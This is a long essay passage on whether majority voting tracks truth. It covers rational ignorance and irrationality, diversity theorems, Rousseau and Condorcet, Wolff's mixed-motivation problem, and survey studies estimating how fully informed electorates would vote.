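Whether the uninformed lean the wrong way may depend on why they are uninformed. Downs argued that voters stay uninformed because learning about politics is not worth their time. Caplan's *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy* gives the example of a voter who could spend an hour finding out that one candidate's policies would be worth $100 more to her than the other's. The hour is worth $100 times the probability that her vote decides the election, which is a hundredth of a cent if that probability is one in a million. Economists call her choice to stay uninformed "rational ignorance."

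Voters' ignorance alone does not show that majority rule fails, because if ignorant voters guess at random, the informed minority still decides. Downs thought ignorance was enough. In a passage that DBx (2017) quotes on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, he says that the individual does not get enough information "to discover his true views", and that elections therefore fail to reflect "the true consent of the governed". But while his theory gives a reason to expect that people will know little, it doesn't give one to expect that their mistakes will lean one way.

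Voters' errors can become one-sided when somebody has a reason to exploit their ignorance. A law that costs each voter a few cents may bring an industry millions. No voter will take the trouble to find out about it, but the industry can afford lobbyists and can help friendly politicians pay for misleading advertisements. As Caplan explains, the advertisements work because the voters are uninformed. Millions of people see the same advertisements, so their errors have a common cause.

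Caplan's own theory, which he calls rational irrationality, predicts bias more directly. He argues that people enjoy holding some beliefs and dislike giving them up. A comforting falsehood can harm them in private life, which gives them a reason to check it, but basing a vote on it does them almost no harm.

He illustrates this with Robinson Crusoe, who likes to think that only Europeans can farm. If Crusoe is alone with Friday and keeps him from farming, both are poorer. In a second case, 1,000 Crusoes vote on whether 1,000 Fridays may farm. A ban would cost each Crusoe $1,000, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote. Supporting the ban therefore costs a Crusoe only 0.001 × $1,000 = $1 on average. If most of them would give up a dollar to keep their flattering belief, the ban passes and every Crusoe loses $1,000.

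In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, Caplan (2001) argues that rational ignorance explains why people have so little information about politics, but not why their beliefs are systematically biased or why they are so certain of them. He proposes that people hold false beliefs they enjoy, but this explains systematic bias only if many people enjoy the *same* false belief. If half the electorate liked to think that imports ruin a country and the other half liked to think that imports never hurt anyone, their errors might cancel. Caplan thinks the first belief is far more popular because blaming foreigners comforts people or makes them proud, and he supports this with survey data comparing the public with economists. If he is right, candidates will compete to offer more protection from imports than is good for the average voter, because that is what the average voter asks for.

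The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman objects, in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), that Caplan writes as if economics were so obvious that only a wilful person could get it wrong. *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance* likewise attributes economic errors to ignorance that nobody has chosen. On this view, ignorance can produce a bias even in people who are not vain and do not enjoy being wrong. When foreign competition closes a factory, everyone can see the lost jobs, while the jobs that trade creates are scattered and hard to trace. Millions of people could sincerely conclude that trade destroys jobs overall, and if that is false, they would all be wrong in the same direction.

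Friedman also takes Caplan to mean that people know they are wrong and prefer it that way. That seems too strong, since Caplan mostly describes people who don't check what they would like to believe. The disagreement matters in practice because a good explanation should change the minds of voters who are honestly ignorant, whereas people who enjoy a belief will resist. Caplan says that it takes hours to teach students why trade benefits both sides, and that a distressing number relapse after the exam. This fits his theory, but the relapse could also be ordinary forgetting, since students forget a good deal of chemistry too, and they have no wish to disbelieve it.

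### The defence from diversity

If the trouble is that voters make the same mistakes, having voters who think differently should help. Suppose three people are each right about two questions in three. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 74 per cent of the time. If they all make their mistakes on the same questions, it is right 67 per cent of the time. If each question is missed by exactly one person, the majority is always right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this last pattern, in which errors are negatively correlated, as a rare but interesting possibility. Partly overlapping errors can be worse than identical ones. Suppose half the questions are each missed by two people, the other half are missed by nobody, and each person is wrong equally often. Each person is still right two times in three, but the majority is right only half the time.

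The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known case for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value, and a solver has to find a high one. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checks the positions that many places ahead, moves whenever one is better, and stops when none is. In a team, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and they keep taking turns until nobody can improve. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best individual solvers with a team of ten chosen at random. The random team usually did better, because the best solvers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

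Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion. It assumes, among other things, that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that whenever a team gets stuck on a worse answer, someone in the pool can improve on it. If the pool is large enough, a team drawn from it at random then beats a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals are effectively copies of one another.

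The political theorist Hélène Landemore applied this to politics in *Democratic Reason* (2013). Nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face or whose way of thinking will help with them. She therefore argues that the safest way to get enough diversity is to include everyone, in discussion as well as in the final vote. She also uses an identity that Scott Page had popularised for groups that average their guesses:

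(group's error)² = average of the members' (errors)² − variance of their guesses.

If a bridge will cost £100 million and two people guess £90 million and £120 million, their average is off by £5 million. In millions, their squared errors average 250 and the variance of their guesses is 225, which leaves 25, the squared error of their average. The squared error of an average always equals the average squared error minus the variance, so for a given level of individual error, more varied guesses mean a better average. But if both people guess £20 million higher, the variance is still 225 and their average is off by £25 million, because variety in the guesses does not remove an error that everyone shares.

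The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized Hong and Page's work in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She argued that their theorem is close to trivial, since it assumes that the pool can always improve on a wrong answer and then compares a mixed team with a team of clones. She also thought that their simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which are familiar in computer searches, and had little to do with diversity among people. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), using further simulations to argue that differences between the solvers' methods explain the result.

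That reply helps Hong and Page more than it helps Landemore. On a ring of random values, skill at one problem barely predicts skill at the next, so a team has hardly any expertise to lose. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found in 2019 that when neighbouring positions have similar values, ability carries over better, and teams of the best solvers can outperform diverse teams. Political problems probably include both kinds. Someone who understands one banking crisis will have some idea of what to do about the next, though perhaps not about an epidemic.

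The philosopher Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, objects that voters are not much like Hong and Page's solvers. The solvers agree about what counts as a better answer and recognise one as soon as somebody finds it, whereas voters often disagree about which answers are better. If most voters wrongly believe that a tariff will make them richer, they will see a neighbour's proposal to abolish it as a change for the worse, even though it would be an improvement. Brennan adds that a theorem cannot show that democracies are wise unless real citizens meet its assumptions, and that only evidence can establish whether they do.

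Landemore answers critics such as Caplan partly by arguing that experts can share biases too, and that people with different experiences are more likely to notice them. The 2007 panel of economists fits her argument. A more varied panel might have included a mortgage broker who knew that borrowers were lying about their incomes. But if the panel had only voted, one broker would not have changed the result. The broker would have had to speak before the vote, and the economists would have had to believe what she said.

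## Voting for one's own interest and voting for the common good

Voters in an election may be answering different questions, unlike the economists in the 2007 example, whom the government asked the same one. Bentham and Miller took a vote for a policy to mean roughly "this serves me". On a rival reading it means "this is best for all of us", which changes what counts as a mistake. In the vote of 100 people, a policy that would have benefited 60 lost because 15 of them voted no. Those 15 may have known they would gain, but thought it wrong to do so at the expense of the other 40.

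Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the best-known version of this reading in *The Social Contract* (1762). He held that a law is legitimate only if it comes from the general will, which is what all citizens will in common as members of one community. A citizen who votes is giving an opinion about what the general will is. If most people vote the other way, Rousseau thinks he should conclude that "this proves merely that I was in error". Rousseau says that a man who sells his vote answers a different question, namely whether the proposal is good for some person or party.

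Rousseau did not expect this to work everywhere. In the chapter of *The Social Contract* titled "That the General Will Is Indestructible", he describes simple, upright people for whom the common good is "everywhere clearly apparent". He also confined the general will to matters that affect everyone, and left decisions about particular people to the government. A bypass that helps one street and harms the next would arguably fall outside the general will.

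### Rousseau and Condorcet

Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, argued that Condorcet's jury theorem explains Rousseau's confidence in the assembly. On their reading, there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and a majority vote is the most reliable way to find it if everyone is trying to. The theorem also seemed to explain why Rousseau disliked factions, since people who vote as a bloc count as only one independent judge. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989) contains replies by Estlund and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, along with Grofman and Feld's response.

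Estlund pointed out that a faction could decide how to vote by an internal majority vote, which might make the bloc more reliable than its members. Grofman and Feld replied with an example of nine voters, each with a competence of 0.6. If they vote separately, the majority is right 73.3 per cent of the time. If they form three groups of three, and each group votes as a bloc, this falls to 71.6 per cent. If five of them decide by majority how to vote as a bloc, and then outvote the other four, it falls to 68.3 per cent.

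These losses are real but modest. Estlund thought Rousseau's more important complaint was that members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction, so their votes provide no evidence about the common good to pool with everyone else's. Grofman and Feld agreed.

The theorem helps Rousseau only if citizens judge the common good better than chance, and Waldron doubted that they would. Rousseau himself wrote that the people always wills the good but "by no means always sees it". Condorcet also warned that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that on many questions its members would be more likely wrong than right. One of his remedies was to let ordinary people choose representatives who knew more than they did. Another was to limit popular votes to protecting people's safety, freedom and possessions, where he thought voters would know enough to judge because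 their own interests were at stake. Condorcet therefore trusted people to judge the common good mainly where they could recognize it as their own interest, which is close to Bentham's view.

Waldron put more hope in discussion, and denied that it undermines the theorem's independence premise. Two citizens' votes are not independent if one votes for a bill just because the other does, but he thought they could still be independent if one had persuaded the other with an argument. The theorem then applies to whatever competence people have after discussion. His point about the mathematics is fair, but a bad argument that persuades nearly everyone would mislead the majority, just as the published figures misled the economists.

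A more basic objection is that Rousseau never meant the vote as evidence. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* argues that, for him, the majority's opinion is what makes something the general will, so there is no independent fact for the majority to be right about. This reading would explain why the losing voter has to admit his error, but it is harder to reconcile with Rousseau's remark that people don't always see the good they want.

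Joshua Cohen's 1986 essay "An Epistemic Conception of Democracy" developed the view without Rousseau's claim that the majority is infallible. Cohen was responding to a debate about William Riker, a political scientist who had argued that voting cannot reveal a popular will because different voting rules can produce different winners from the same preferences. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), Cohen suggested that Riker might be right about a purely procedural account of the general will. On Cohen's own account, decisions are correct if they meet a standard, such as justice or the common good, that doesn't depend on the result of the vote. Votes express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, and citizens adjust those beliefs partly in response to what others believe, so losing a vote can give someone a reason to reconsider her view without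 proving it wrong.

### When voters answer different questions

Some people probably vote for their own interest and others for the common good. Jonathan Wolff showed in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994) that their combined votes can produce a result that serves neither purpose.

Suppose option A would benefit 40 per cent of voters and option B the other 60 per cent. Half of the people who would benefit from A, or 20 per cent of all voters, also think that A is best for the community. So do a third of the people who would benefit from B, which is another 20 per cent of all voters. A is therefore in the interest of 40 per cent, and 40 per cent think it is right. How it does in the vote depends on who votes on which ground:

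| Grounds on which people vote | Vote for A |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes for their own interest | 40% |
| Everyone votes for the common good | 40% |
| Those who gain from A vote for their interest, the rest for the common good | 60% |
| Those who gain from A vote for the common good, the rest for their interest | 20% |

Each person's interests and beliefs are the same in every row. In the third row A wins with 60 per cent of the vote, which shows only that 60 per cent of people had a reason of one kind or the other to vote for it. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that 60 per cent benefit from A, or that 60 per cent think it right.

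Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) gives Wolff's original figures. A again benefits 40 per cent of voters, but only 20 per cent, spread evenly through the electorate, think it is for the common good. If those who benefit from A vote for their own interest and everyone else votes for the common good, A gets 40 + (0.2 × 60) = 52 per cent. In general, if a share *b* of voters benefit from A and a share *g* think it is for the common good, with beliefs spread evenly, A gets *b* + (1 − *b*)*g*. An option that benefits 30 per cent, and that 30 per cent think is for the common good, would win with 51 per cent.

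If B really is best for the community, then 80 per cent of the people in Wolff's example have judged the common good correctly, far more than Condorcet's theorem requires. The majority still gets it wrong because only 60 per cent of the electorate voted for what they thought was the common good. More than five in six of those voters would have to support B for it to win.

Wolff's result depends on some people being wrong about the common good, though these mistakes can do harm even if they are uncommon. If nobody made any mistakes, an option that was neither best for the community nor in the majority's interest could attract only the minority who gained from it.

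Mill wanted people to vote for what they think right, while Bentham wanted them to vote to protect their own happiness. An electorate in which some people do one and some do the other can do worse, by both men's standards, than one in which everybody votes on the same ground. The political philosopher Annabelle Lever notes that the small literature on the ethics of voting tends to assume, without argument, that people must vote for the common good. Wolff's example suggests that persuading only some voters to do so could be harmful.

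Surveys can't easily tell people who vote for their own interest from people who vote for the common good. The political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet distinguished "pocketbook" voters, who support the government when they themselves have been doing well, from "sociotropic" voters, who support it when they think the national economy has. American surveys have generally found that people's views of the national economy predict their votes better than their own finances do. This doesn't show that most people vote for the common good, because, as Lovett (2022) points out in *Voter Motivation*, a sociotropic voter may be entirely selfish and back whoever is good for the economy because he expects to share in the gains.

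Many people may vote for neither their own interest nor the common good. Lovett argues that voters are often driven by loyalty to a group, probably their party in most cases. He cites experiments by the psychologist Henri Tajfel, who sorted people into groups by which of two abstract paintings they preferred and asked them to share out money. They tended to put their own group ahead of the other, even when another split would have given everybody more. Voters like this would be answering the question Rousseau attributed to factions, or perhaps an even narrower one about which side should win.

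### Accounts that expect voters to be wrong

Since Condorcet's theorem requires so many conditions to hold, some defenders of majority rule have tried to do without it. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, begins with two explanations of why people should obey a law they voted against. One is that the procedure was fair, but Estlund thinks a coin toss, which is perfectly fair, wouldn't give people much reason to obey. The other, Rousseau's, is that the law is correct. On this view, an incorrect law has no authority, and a citizen on the losing side of a properly conducted vote has to give up her own judgment.

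Estlund argues that the jury theorem does not give a voter who thinks a law is wrong a reason to defer to the majority. The theorem applies only if voters do better than chance, and she has no firmer basis for believing that they do than for believing that the law is wrong. Her disagreement with the result is itself a good reason to doubt that voters do better than chance.

His own view, epistemic proceduralism, is that a law is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that tends to reach correct decisions. The procedure has to be better than chance and the best one available, on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. The losing voter should obey the law, but she can still think it is mistaken and try to get it repealed. Similarly, people can accept that a court's verdict is binding and still believe that the jury got it wrong.

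This requires much less than Rousseau did. Suppose a huge electorate has a competence of 0.51 on 60 per cent of questions and only 0.2 on the rest. The average voter is right less than 39 per cent of the time, but the majority is right on about 60 per cent of questions. Estlund uses this example to show that majority rule could be modestly reliable without being nearly infallible. He doesn't rely on it, because he doubts that real voters are independent enough for the theorem to apply. He points instead to social conditions that might help a public judge well. For example, every adult is allowed to take part, people with varied experiences hear each other's arguments and judge them on their merits, and participants sincerely consider what is just rather than what would help their own group. He doesn't claim to show that these conditions are enough, and Wolff's electorate would not meet the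 last one.

Gerald Gaus objected that Estlund had given no good reason to prefer majority voting to "Queen for a Day", in which a randomly chosen citizen makes the decision. That citizen might be wise or foolish, and Estlund conceded that nobody had studied whether the occasional wise decision would make up for the occasional disaster.

Estlund also admits that he knows of no widely accepted moral principle that implies a duty to obey mistaken laws. He extends the idea that people should accept a fair settlement when their interests conflict. The extension seems reasonable for ordinary mistakes, such as an inefficient tax. It is less convincing where a majority is predictably worse than chance, as it might be when judging the rights of a group that most voters despise. It isn't clear why the majority's good record on taxes should oblige members of that group to accept its judgment about their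 rights.

Estlund explains why people should obey a mistaken law, while Elizabeth Anderson's "The Epistemology of Democracy" (2006) is more about how they find out that it is mistaken. Anderson draws on the American philosopher John Dewey and treats democracy as a way for people to solve shared problems by experiment. In her account, a law is a guess about what will work. Citizens find out how it affects them, and elections, protests and a free press let them tell the government, which can then change the law. People who opposed it are often the first to notice its faults, so their dissent is still useful after they have lost the vote.

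In a simple model, voters choose between two policies, one better than the other. At each election, they replace the policy in force with probability *d* if it is the worse one and *g* if it is the better one. In the long run, the better policy is in force for a share *d*/(*d* + *g*) of the time, whichever policy they started with. If voters replace the worse policy half the time and the better one a tenth of the time, the better policy will be in force about 83 per cent of the time.

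This still requires some competence, since *d* has to be larger than *g*. But voters are judging a policy they have lived under, which is easier than predicting its effects. Bentham attributed the same advantage to the man who knows he is hungry. This advantage is much smaller if voters blame a good policy for a bad harvest, or if the harm builds up over a lifetime, as Mill feared it might with a tax on machinery. The next electorate can also do little to correct some mistakes, such as starting a war.

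### Whether there is a correct answer

All of this assumes that a political decision can be correct or incorrect independently of the vote, which some philosophers deny. In his *Introduction* (2008) to a collection of papers on epistemic democracy, Estlund describes Fabienne Peter's view that the only standard for a right decision is what the group arrives at by deliberating and voting. Estlund replies that when a group deliberates irrationally, it is hard to believe that whatever it decides is right. If only a *proper* process settles what is right, a real majority can still be mistaken, because actual deliberation may fall short of that process.

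Defenders of the epistemic view can use this reply without making very ambitious claims about moral truth. Cohen wrote in a later essay that democratic outcomes are legitimate if free and equal people would agree to them after reasoned discussion. Estlund observes that this standard refers to an imaginary procedure. The standard is therefore independent of the actual vote, which is the only independence an epistemic account needs.

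Schamberger argues that jury-theorem accounts face a problem whichever standard of correctness they choose. Suppose, as moral realists believe, that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If parliaments nearly always discovered these facts, they would mostly agree with one another, and their views would not keep changing. But parliaments have passed opposite laws on same-sex marriage, euthanasia and drugs, so Schamberger concludes that the theorem's conditions are not met.

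One reply is that the right law may depend on a country's circumstances. Schamberger accepts that this explains some differences, such as how much an indebted country should spend. To argue that it doesn't explain most of them, he imagines that members of the British Parliament and the US Congress swap seats for some years and settle permanently in the other country, so that they have to live with the results. He expects the British members to raise American spending on health care and cut military spending, which would suggest that the disagreement comes from the politicians rather than their countries' circumstances. This is plausible, but only a conjecture. Another reply is that parliaments are gradually converging on the right answers, as more of them legalise same-sex marriage. Schamberger answers that many Western states have also converged on tighter immigration rules and more protectionism,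 which he doubts are correct.

His argument works well against the claim that majorities are almost infallible. It is weaker against more modest claims, although he thinks it applies to them too. Two parliaments that were each right 80 per cent of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would disagree on 32 per cent of questions (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). So frequent disagreement is compatible with the moderate reliability Estlund asks for. But it doesn't establish that reliability, since two parliaments that were each right only 20 per cent of the time would disagree just as often.

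The alternative is a standard that depends on what people think. A decision might be correct if it fits the community's prevailing values, or if it is right from the majority's point of view. Members of parliament could then find the correct answer fairly easily, using opinion polls. But many of them vote for their party, their conscience or their idea of the national interest, so Wolff's problem arises again in the legislature. These standards also leave little room to criticise a majority. If most people in a country opposed same-sex marriage, a supporter of it who accepted the majority standard would have to call a ban correct.

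Schamberger uses the dilemma to challenge epistemic accounts to be clearer about their standards, not to refute them all, and he exempts accounts that rely on deliberation instead of the jury theorem. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can also use voters' interests as the standard. Whether a tax on machinery will leave a labourer poorer does not depend on moral facts or on how many people believe it will. A majority can therefore be wrong about the tax's effect even if nobody can be wrong about justice. But the vote will show what labourers believe about their wages only if they vote on the basis of those beliefs.

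## What studies of voters have found

A vote can show what labourers believe about their wages only if they have beliefs about their wages. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that most Americans had no real opinion on many of the issues their politicians fought over. He used a survey that had asked the same people the same policy questions three times in four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 in 20 of its members would have taken the same side both times.

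Converse also looked at how people's answers changed. When people change their minds gradually, a recent answer is a better guide to their present view than an old one. In his data, people's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. The only plausible explanation he could find was the "black and white" model, in which some people had a fixed opinion and everyone else answered at random. He came to call the random answers non-attitudes, and Miller later applied the model to majority voting. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, which asked whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. Converse estimated that less than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, perhaps because a small third group had really changed their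 minds.

If a share *F* of people have fixed opinions, the model predicts that ½(1 + *F*) will take the same side twice. A share of 13 in 20 gives an *F* of 0.3, so about 30 per cent of people would have had a fixed opinion on a typical question. Those people would usually decide a referendum on that question.

Badly written questions could also produce unstable answers, but Converse replied that people who had shown a special interest in an issue gave much steadier answers to the same questions. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later suggested that answers may also be unstable because people have conflicting opinions. A woman who wants both better housing and lower taxes may answer according to whichever comes to mind that day. Her answers will still lean one way if one consideration usually outweighs the other.

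People's answers were steadier when a question plainly affected a group they recognised, such as Black Americans, and their party loyalty was the steadiest of all. Someone with no opinion on housing policy may therefore still firmly support a party.

### Estimating an informed vote

Surveys since Converse's have also found that voters know little. The legal scholar Ilya Somin reports that in the American National Election Study of 2000, the average respondent got 14.4 of 31 political questions right, and about a quarter did no better than if they had guessed. But voters may not need to know the answers. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) describes the usual argument that people can rely on party labels, statements by opinion leaders, or their own finances to vote as if they were informed.

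This defence makes a prediction that researchers can test. If shortcuts work, poorly informed people should vote like well-informed people who otherwise resemble them. The standard test has four steps:

1. Take a survey that records how people voted, how much they know about politics, and characteristics such as age, income, education, race, sex and religion.
2. Estimate how votes vary with knowledge among people who share the same characteristics. Knowledge may go with different votes in different groups.
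3. Predict how each person would vote with the same characteristics and the highest level of knowledge.
4. Add up these predictions and compare the total with the actual vote.

For example, suppose that half of all voters live in union households, and that 80 per cent of the voters in each half are uninformed and split evenly between two parties. Among informed voters, the Democrat gets 70 per cent in union households and 40 per cent in other households. She gets 51 per cent of the vote, but would get 55 per cent if everyone voted like the informed people in their own half. Individuals' chances of voting for her differ from those of informed people in their half by 12 percentage points on average, but her total differs by only 4, because the errors in the two halves partly cancel.

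The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in "Uninformed Votes" (1996). He measured knowledge by interviewers' ratings of how well informed people seemed. An individual's probability of voting for a candidate differed from the informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Many of these errors cancelled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. An incumbent who won 53 per cent of the vote might have won about 48 per cent if voters had been fully informed.

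In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels looks back on the study and says that people's actual choices fell about halfway between a coin toss and the estimate of how they would have voted if informed. The shortcuts therefore helped, but less than their defenders had claimed. Overall results differed from the informed estimates by an average of 3 percentage points, and there was strong evidence in the four elections from 1980 to 1992 that voters' errors had not canceled out.

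Researchers elsewhere have found effects of a similar size. In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij reports that André Blais and colleagues simulated six Canadian elections and found an average effect of 2.3 points, probably enough to change the outcome of one. Henrik Oscarsson's simulations of six Swedish elections gave right-wing parties an average gain of 2.7 points and probably changed two outcomes. Ahlstrom-Vij applied the method to data from a large survey on the 2016 referendum on Britain's membership of the European Union. Simulating full information changed estimated support for Remain by 4.3 points. Leave won with 51.9 per cent of the vote, so a change of half that size could have reversed the result.

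### Opinions on policies

Party labels give voters some guidance in an election, but a policy question may come without one. In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Scott Althaus applied a similar method to survey questions about policy. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, the estimated opinion of an informed public differed by an average of 6.5 points from the opinion people expressed, and the difference was often large enough to change which side had the most support. The informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the proper limits of government.

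Althaus's results suggest that better-informed people want less from government in some areas, though they don't show that ignorant people simply favour one party. Caplan welcomes this in Bet On It's *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ* as highly compatible with his own findings about economic beliefs. The political scientist Robert Erikson was less convinced and pointed out, among other things, that Althaus's informed public wanted fewer government services but was more willing to support taxes. These preferences need not conflict, since someone worried about government debt could hold both. But Erikson's example shows how hard such estimates are to check, because nobody knows independently what an informed public would want.

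In experiments published in 2001, Martin Gilens told a randomly chosen part of a survey sample that the crime rate had been falling, or how little of the federal budget went to foreign aid, and then asked about policy. People who heard about crime were less likely to want more spending on prisons, and people who heard about aid were less likely to want aid cut. Because the selection was random, differences in education or values could not explain the results.

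Gilens found that the facts had the greatest effect on people who already knew a lot about politics in general. Someone who can name the Chief Justice and both her senators may still believe that foreign aid takes up a large part of the budget. She would count as informed on a general knowledge test, so estimates like Bartels's and Althaus's would not correct for her mistake. Other experimenters have found that people sometimes keep their opinions after hearing the relevant facts, so Gilens's results may not hold for every issue.

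### Why the estimates disagree

In a 2011 study, Jay Dow extended Bartels's method to the presidential elections from 1992 to 2004. He estimated that more knowledge would mainly make people more likely to vote and more firmly attached to the side they already favoured. Only a few would change their votes, and those changes would largely cancel out. But the extra turnout would have helped the Democrats in two of the four elections.

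The results differ partly because the two studies share only the 1992 election. Bartels's largest effect was an advantage for incumbents, and no incumbent ran in 2000. Dow also accounted for people who did not vote, whereas Bartels compared votes for the two main parties. Dow first tried to reproduce Bartels's results for 1988 and 1992, but he could not recreate the original data exactly, and some of his estimates differed noticeably.

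Bartels and Dow also counted changes differently. Bartels used each person's probability of voting for a candidate, while Dow assigned each person to whichever choice was most probable. Suppose everyone turns out and a thousand people each have a 52 per cent chance of voting Democratic, which would rise to 57 per cent if they were informed. Bartels's method would show the Democrats' share rising by 5 points. Dow's would show no change, because it would count all thousand as Democratic voters both before and after. Dow's method can also exaggerate a change, since a rise in the probability from 49 to 51 per cent would move all thousand people from one party to the other.

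*Do Voters Trust Other Voters?* (McMurray 2025) used decades of American National Election Study data to show that citizens with better-informed peers were more likely to abstain. McMurray takes this to mean that they recognise they could be wrong and leave the decision to people who may know better. If so, abstention removes some of the ignorant votes that would otherwise have to average out under Condorcet's theorem. But people who abstain also lose their say, and Miller's work showed what can happen when one side is better informed than the other.

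Most studies compare different people at one time, which shows that informed people vote differently but not that information is the reason. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Sekhon instead used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once during a campaign. He matched people who became better informed with people who started out similar but did not. In the United States, the two groups had different voting intentions in September, but the difference had vanished by election day. Sekhon suggests that the campaign gives people the cues they need in time to vote. In Mexico's 2000 election the difference persisted, which he attributes to weaker parties, interest groups and other sources of guidance in new democracies.

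Sekhon's comparison is closer to an experiment than Bartels's, but its question is narrower, because what people learn in a few months of a campaign may be much less than the gap in knowledge between the best-informed and worst-informed voters. His result also does not show that Americans vote wisely. He says that public opinion in established democracies is often mistaken, but that attentive and inattentive people make the same mistakes. If so, the usual comparison between the two groups would not reveal those mistakes.

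It is also uncertain which party would gain if voters knew more. Researchers writing for LSE (2014) found that Americans who gained political knowledge moved towards the Democratic Party, whereas Bartels's estimates imply that an informed electorate would have given Democrats slightly fewer votes. Both could be right, because the first result is about attitudes and the second is about votes, and parties change over time. *Impact of Political Knowledge on the Voting Decision*, a study of Canadian voters, describes the wider disagreement over whether shortcuts make up for ignorance as ongoing.

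### Economists and the public

Caplan used much the same method as Bartels and Althaus, but he compared the public's beliefs about how the economy works with those of economists. His data came from a 1996 survey in which 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 people with doctorates in economics answered the same questions. In several questions, respondents rated a possible reason why the economy was not doing better as a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The public tended to call high spending on foreign aid a major reason, while most of the economists said it was not a reason.

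Across the survey, the public was more suspicious of markets and of dealings with foreigners than economists were. They also worried more about losing jobs to machines and other ways of saving labour, and were more pessimistic about the economy in general. These differences ran in consistent directions, so they would not cancel out in a vote. Caplan explains them by rational irrationality, but honest ignorance would produce the same survey results.

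Economists could also differ from the public because they are richer, have safer jobs, or lean towards a particular ideology. Caplan therefore estimated what an "enlightened public" would believe if it had economists' training but kept the public's own incomes, job security, party loyalties and ideology. Self-interest and ideology together explained at most about a fifth of the gap between economists and the public. Adjusting for party and ideology alone made the gap slightly larger, so economists were not simply repeating conservative opinions.

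Caplan attributes the remaining four fifths to the economists' knowledge. That is reasonable for many of the questions, but the remainder also includes the effects of everything the survey did not measure. People who already like markets may be more likely to study economics, and students may pick up their teachers' attitudes along with the facts. The two groups may also interpret a question differently. A factory worker asked how the economy is doing may think of his own town, while an economist may think of national income.

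Caplan's data nevertheless bear more directly on Mill's worry about the tax on machinery than most of this research does. A voter who overestimates how many jobs machines destroy is likely to misjudge the tax, even if he knows where each candidate stands on it. But the survey doesn't show how he will vote, and some of the beliefs it covers may have little effect on anyone's choice of candidate.

### Voting correctly

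Richard Lau and David Redlawsk set a lower standard than Bartels or Caplan, calling a vote correct if it goes to the candidate who best matches the voter's own preferences. In a laboratory version of a presidential campaign, they gave people limited time to look up information about invented candidates before voting. They then gave the participants much fuller information and asked if they would still have voted the same way. About 70 per cent said they would.

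Lau and Redlawsk studied real elections, using survey answers about party, policies and the candidates' performance to work out each respondent's correct candidate. Bartels reports that about 70 per cent of voters, on average, chose the candidate who matched them best. He objects that the researchers took people's policy positions and judgments of performance as given, although these may be mistaken too. Miller's simulated referendums had the same limitation.

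Lau and Redlawsk asked whether it is enough for 70 per cent of voters to choose correctly. As Miller's condition implies, the answer depends on how the mistakes are distributed. Suppose candidate A is the correct choice for 55 per cent of voters and B for 45 per cent. If 70 per cent of the voters on each side choose correctly, A wins with 52 per cent of the vote. If 65 per cent of A's side and 76 per cent of B's side choose correctly, A loses with about 47 per cent, although 70 per cent of all voters still choose correctly.

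*Issue Knowledge and Perceptions of Agreement in the 2004 Presidential General Election* used a large post-election survey and found that voters' mistakes about where the candidates stood helped George W. Bush more than John Kerry. On the four issues it tested, more people thought they agreed with Bush than actually did. Bush had this advantage even though voters knew the candidates' positions better than they had in 2000.

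*Civic Option* describes an experiment on local elections, where voters often know almost nothing about the candidates. People who received party endorsements and a voter guide were more likely to choose candidates who shared their policy views than people who received neither. When people could choose whether to receive information, most wanted it, including many with little interest in politics. This fits Downs's account that people stay uninformed because collecting information takes work, since here someone else had done that work.

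### Judging governments by results

Some defenders of voters say voters do not need to know about policies or candidates' positions. In 1981 the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that even uninformed citizens know what life has been like under the present government and can vote accordingly. This is the kind of judgment Bentham trusted most.

But party loyalty can distort people's memory of the recent past. Bartels cites a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. In 1996 most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. People who knew more about politics in general were often the most likely to make such mistakes. Voters also tend to judge a president by the economy in the election year and forget the years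 before it. Bartels estimates that this habit decided three of the nine elections that Republicans won between the Second World War and 2008, because incomes had grown faster in election years under Republican presidents.

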